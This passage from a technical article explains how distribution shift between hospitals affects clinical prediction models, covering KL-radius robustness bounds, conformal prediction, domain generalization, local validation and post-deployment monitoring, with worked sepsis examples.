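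The concept shift is the smallest of the three by KL distance, yet it harms the AUROC most. It changes the outcomes of only 40 patients in 1,000, whereas the covariate shift replaces 600 patients with patients of the other kind. The KL distance gives every patient equal weight, but the AUROC compares patients with sepsis to patients without it, so the 100 septic patients matter as much as the other 900. Losing 40 septic patients with a fever therefore changes the AUROC a great deal but barely changes the whole distribution.

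Covering all three shifts would require a radius of 0.83, which gives a bound of 77%. An analyst who has the target features can do better by using importance weights for the change in patient mix and keeping the robust bound for the remaining change.

In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) apply the same idea to prediction sets. They prove that the worst-case cut-off is an ordinary cut-off at a higher coverage level. To guarantee 90% coverage for shifts up to the distance of the concept shift, the analyst aims for 95.2% coverage in the development data. For shifts up to the distance of the covariate shift, the level would be about 99.999%, and with 1,000 patients the sets would have to contain every outcome.

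### The choice of radius

The KL distance has two parts:

KL = KL for P(X) + average over target patients of the KL for P(Y|X)

A hospital without outcome data can measure only the first part of the distance. That part is the whole distance for the covariate shift, less than a tenth of it for the prevalence shift (0.004 of 0.051), and none of it for the concept shift. The features therefore give a lower bound on the radius but no upper bound.

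Development data can't show how much data from another site or a later period will differ from them. Splitting the development data at random gives two groups with almost the same distribution. Splitting them by year or ward is more useful because it shows how much patients and outcomes have varied so far, but it can't show the effect of a drug that doctors will start using next year.

Cauchois and colleagues estimate a plausible amount of shift from the data and describe their approach as "well-motivated, but still heuristic". They prove that coverage is almost exactly right if the true distance is within the chosen radius, but the proof does not apply if the analyst has chosen too small a radius.

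The user must also choose how to measure distance. The KL distance is infinite if the target hospital has any kind of patient that the development data lack, so no radius would cover such a hospital. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses a distance that allows both small changes to every record and larger changes to a few. In tests on altered images, ordinary conformal prediction lost more coverage as the changes grew, while this method and that of Cauchois and colleagues kept it. But coverage under Cauchois and colleagues' method was so sensitive to the radius that the researchers found it hard to choose a radius that gave small prediction sets. They had to tune it by experiment, which a hospital without outcome data cannot do.

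### An assumed change in risk

Doctors may find it easier to judge a change in risk than a KL distance. Let Δ be the average change in P(Y|X) among the target patients:

Δ = Σ P_target(x) |P_target(Y = 1 | x) − P_dev(Y = 1 | x)|

If the loss is between 0 and 1, changing a patient's risk by some amount can change the expected loss by at most that amount. With w(x) and ℓ(x) as the weight and the average development loss defined earlier, it follows that

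R_target ≤ Σ P_dev(x) w(x) ℓ(x) + Δ

The first term is the reweighted error. In the hospital where 80% of patients have a fever and the risk of sepsis among them has fallen from 30% to 10%, treating every fever as sepsis has a reweighted error of 57%, and Δ is 0.8 × 20 = 16 percentage points. The bound is therefore 73%, which equals the true error because every change in outcome turns a correct prediction into an error.

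Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove a similar bound that needs no weights in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019). The bound is the sum of the development error, the distance between the feature distributions, and the average change in P(Y|X), taken over whichever population gives the smaller average. In the example, this is 18 + 60 + 4 = 82%. Tian credits a closely related bound to work by Ben-David and others from 2006 and 2010 in *Lecture 2* (2024).

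The value of Δ has to come from outside the development data. Prescription records and clinical trials can supply it if a new treatment is the only change, but an estimate based on statins would have been far too small for the English cardiovascular models.

An analyst can also start from the largest acceptable error and calculate how large a change the certificate can cover. Suppose the patient mix is the same as in development and a hospital accepts an error of up to 25% from classifying every fever as sepsis. The certificate then holds as long as Δ is at most 7 points. Even a treatment that prevented every case of sepsis among patients with a fever would be covered, because Δ would be only 6 points. Stating the limit does not make the assumption true, but it gives doctors a specific claim to dispute.

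### Error rate and clinical usefulness

In that case the error would be 24%, as certified, but all remaining sepsis cases would be in patients without a fever, and the AUROC would be only 0.40. A certificate for the error rate can therefore hold even when the model is useless for finding patients with sepsis.

The error can even fall while discrimination worsens. With a cut-off of 0.5, the fever model never predicts sepsis, so its error equals the prevalence of sepsis, which is 10% at the development hospital and 6% at the concept shift hospital. The AUROC drops from 0.72 to 0.57, but a monitoring system that tracked only accuracy would show an improvement.

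Calibration has the same problem when outcomes are rare. In the English cardiovascular study, allowing for the trend lowered women's average predicted risk by only 0.45 percentage points. A difference that small would add almost nothing to an error bound, but without the correction the model overestimated their average risk by about 50%.

A certificate should therefore cover the quantity that matters for the decision, such as sensitivity, the number of false alarms or the observed-to-expected ratio. This requires a stricter assumption, because an average change of only 4 percentage points among 1,000 patients removes 40 of the 100 cases at the concept shift hospital.

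### Training on many hospitals

Data from several hospitals contain examples of real shifts, including concept shifts. Researchers have used them in at least three ways.

An **invariant predictor** uses only features, or combinations of features, whose relation to the outcome is the same at every training hospital. It should ignore marks on an X-ray that identify the hospital. In theory, its error at a new hospital is predictable if the relation is the same there too. But a relation that was stable across ten hospitals last year can change at all of them when they adopt a new treatment.

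Removing everything that varies can also leave a model with little ability to tell patients with and without a condition apart. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. The AUROC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were matched on age, pain and other characteristics, and to 0.52 when the patients were also matched on hospital factors such as scanner model and the urgency of the order.

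Many neural-network methods learn a summary of the features that has the same distribution at every hospital. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which the summaries match but the outcomes are reversed, so the error rates of any classifier that uses the summary add to 1 across the two settings. They also prove that matching the summaries forces up the combined error when the outcome is more common in one setting than the other.

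In the 2018 X-ray study, 34.2% of images from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the NIH showed pneumonia. If the summaries had the same distribution at both sites, any classifier based on them would flag the same share of images at each, so its error rates at the two sites would add up to at least 33 percentage points.

Early clinical tests of domain generalization methods were discouraging. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) compared eight of them with ordinary training, using X-rays and the eICU database of intensive care records from many US hospitals. The methods did not consistently do better on real X-rays from new sites, and they gave only limited gains in some simulated shifts in the eICU data. Guo's group reported in 2022 that, for intensive care patients in MIMIC-IV, neural networks trained to find relations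 that were stable from 2008 to 2016 were no more robust in 2017–2019 than ordinary networks trained on the same years.

Later studies have found small gains. Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023), in *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, used insurance claims from before and after the switch to ICD-10 codes in October 2015. They weighted patients from before the switch to resemble those from the first three months after it. For predicting heart failure about a year ahead, this raised the area under the precision-recall curve by 0.004 to 0.018 for four types of neural network, from about 0.57 to 0.59. Half of the patients were cases, so guessing would score about 0.50.

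Jeanselme and colleagues' 2025 study of weekday and weekend patients and Bertsimas and colleagues' 2026 study of liver surgery also reported better results with their own methods. In the surgery study, the benefit of weighting towards an average population was clearest when the researchers pooled the patients from all the outside hospitals. This is expected of a model designed for the average hospital, but it gives little assurance about how the model will perform at any particular one. None of these three studies provides a bound on the error at a new hospital.

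If the k hospitals where a model was tested and the next hospital are all random draws from the same population, the chance that the model does worse at the next hospital than at all k others is at most 1 / (k + 1). This bound is 5% for 19 hospitals and 20% for the four health systems that tested the Epic model.

This guarantee needs no assumption about P(X) or P(Y|X), so it also covers concept shifts and different outcome definitions, as long as these are as common among the hospitals already tested as in new ones. The prediction interval for the COVID-19 model, an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.87 in a new cohort, rests on a similar assumption. Such intervals are often wide, but they reflect how much performance has varied.

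The guarantee assumes that hospitals are interchangeable, which is often false. The six academic centres that Bertsimas and colleagues studied are not a random sample from a population that includes small rural hospitals. Future years are not a random draw from past years either. EuroSCORE's overestimate of mortality grew over a decade, so its early results would have been a poor guide to later ones. The guarantee also holds only on average across new hospitals, so it does not apply to one that staff already know is unusual.

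**Partial transportability.** The analyst draws a causal diagram and marks which parts may differ at the new hospital. If these assumptions do not determine the model's error exactly, the analyst calculates the range of errors they allow. In the earlier frailty example, suppose the development hospital found that, among patients with a fever, 50% of frail patients and 10% of robust ones had sepsis. A new hospital has the same share of fever patients but has not recorded frailty. If the two risks are the same there, the overall risk of sepsis with a fever must be between 10% and 50%. Treating every fever as sepsis is then wrong for 14% to 22% of all patients.

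This range includes the hospital with no frail fever patients, where the error is 22%, so the certificate covers a shift that appears as a concept shift in the recorded features. The certificate is more informative than one based on a general distance because it uses medical knowledge about the cause. It would fail if a new treatment changed the two risks, unless the analyst had marked them as parts that could change.

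### What target outcomes add

With outcomes from the target hospital, the analyst does not have to guess the type or size of the shift. An ordinary error bound from 1,000 target patients has a margin of 3.9 percentage points, whatever has changed since development. For prediction sets, Han and colleagues calculate how many outcomes are needed for a finite cut-off. For 90% coverage in both the disease and non-disease groups, with 95% confidence, their formula gives 42 patients with the disease and 42 without. If 6% of patients have sepsis, finding 42 cases takes about 700 patients. Halving the error in the estimated cut-offs takes about four times as many outcomes.

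Measuring calibration and discrimination well takes more patients. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group, which means about 1,700 to 3,300 patients in total at the same frequency of sepsis.

*All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) argues that hospitals should use recurring local validation, rather than external validation, as the ultimate test of a model. Each hospital would test the model on its own past records before using it, then repeat the test regularly. A hospital without suitable records can run the model silently, without showing staff the predictions, and compare the predictions with the outcomes. A silent trial also prevents the model from changing care while the hospital is measuring it. The hospital would use data from the trial to adjust the model to local patients.

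Youssef and colleagues argue that a hospital cannot safely rely on results from a similar hospital, because nobody has a validated measure of similarity and two hospitals with similar patients may have very different equipment and ways of working. This fits the radius problem, since comparing features would not detect those differences if they affected only P(Y|X). But their case against external validation goes a little too far. Small hospitals may never collect enough outcomes for a precise test, and results from many other sites are then the best evidence they have.

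A local test applies only to the period it covers. The reversal argument works just as well for next month's patients as for those at another hospital, so even perfect results to date do not rule out a sudden change. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose regular statistical tests with known error rates. The hospital chooses the largest acceptable loss of performance, τ, and raises an alarm if the data show that

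performance before − performance now > τ

One recommended approach is to test separately for a change in the data and for a loss of performance, then look for the patients most affected. Only the test for a change in the features can be done without outcome data.

A simple test of the fever model compares the number of predicted cases with the number recorded. Among 250 patients at the concept shift hospital, the model predicts 25 cases and about 15 occur. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm would detect this shift about 75% of the time with 250 patients, and almost always with 1,000. A hospital that ran the test every month would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year with no shift.

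Dividing the 5% among the 12 tests would keep the yearly chance of a false alarm below 5%, but each test of 250 patients would then detect the shift only about a third of the time. Dolin and colleagues point to sequential methods, which let analysts check the data repeatedly and still control false alarms. Analysts must still wait for outcomes, which takes years for a model of five-year risk. Dolin and colleagues also cite a review that found surveillance plans for only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration.
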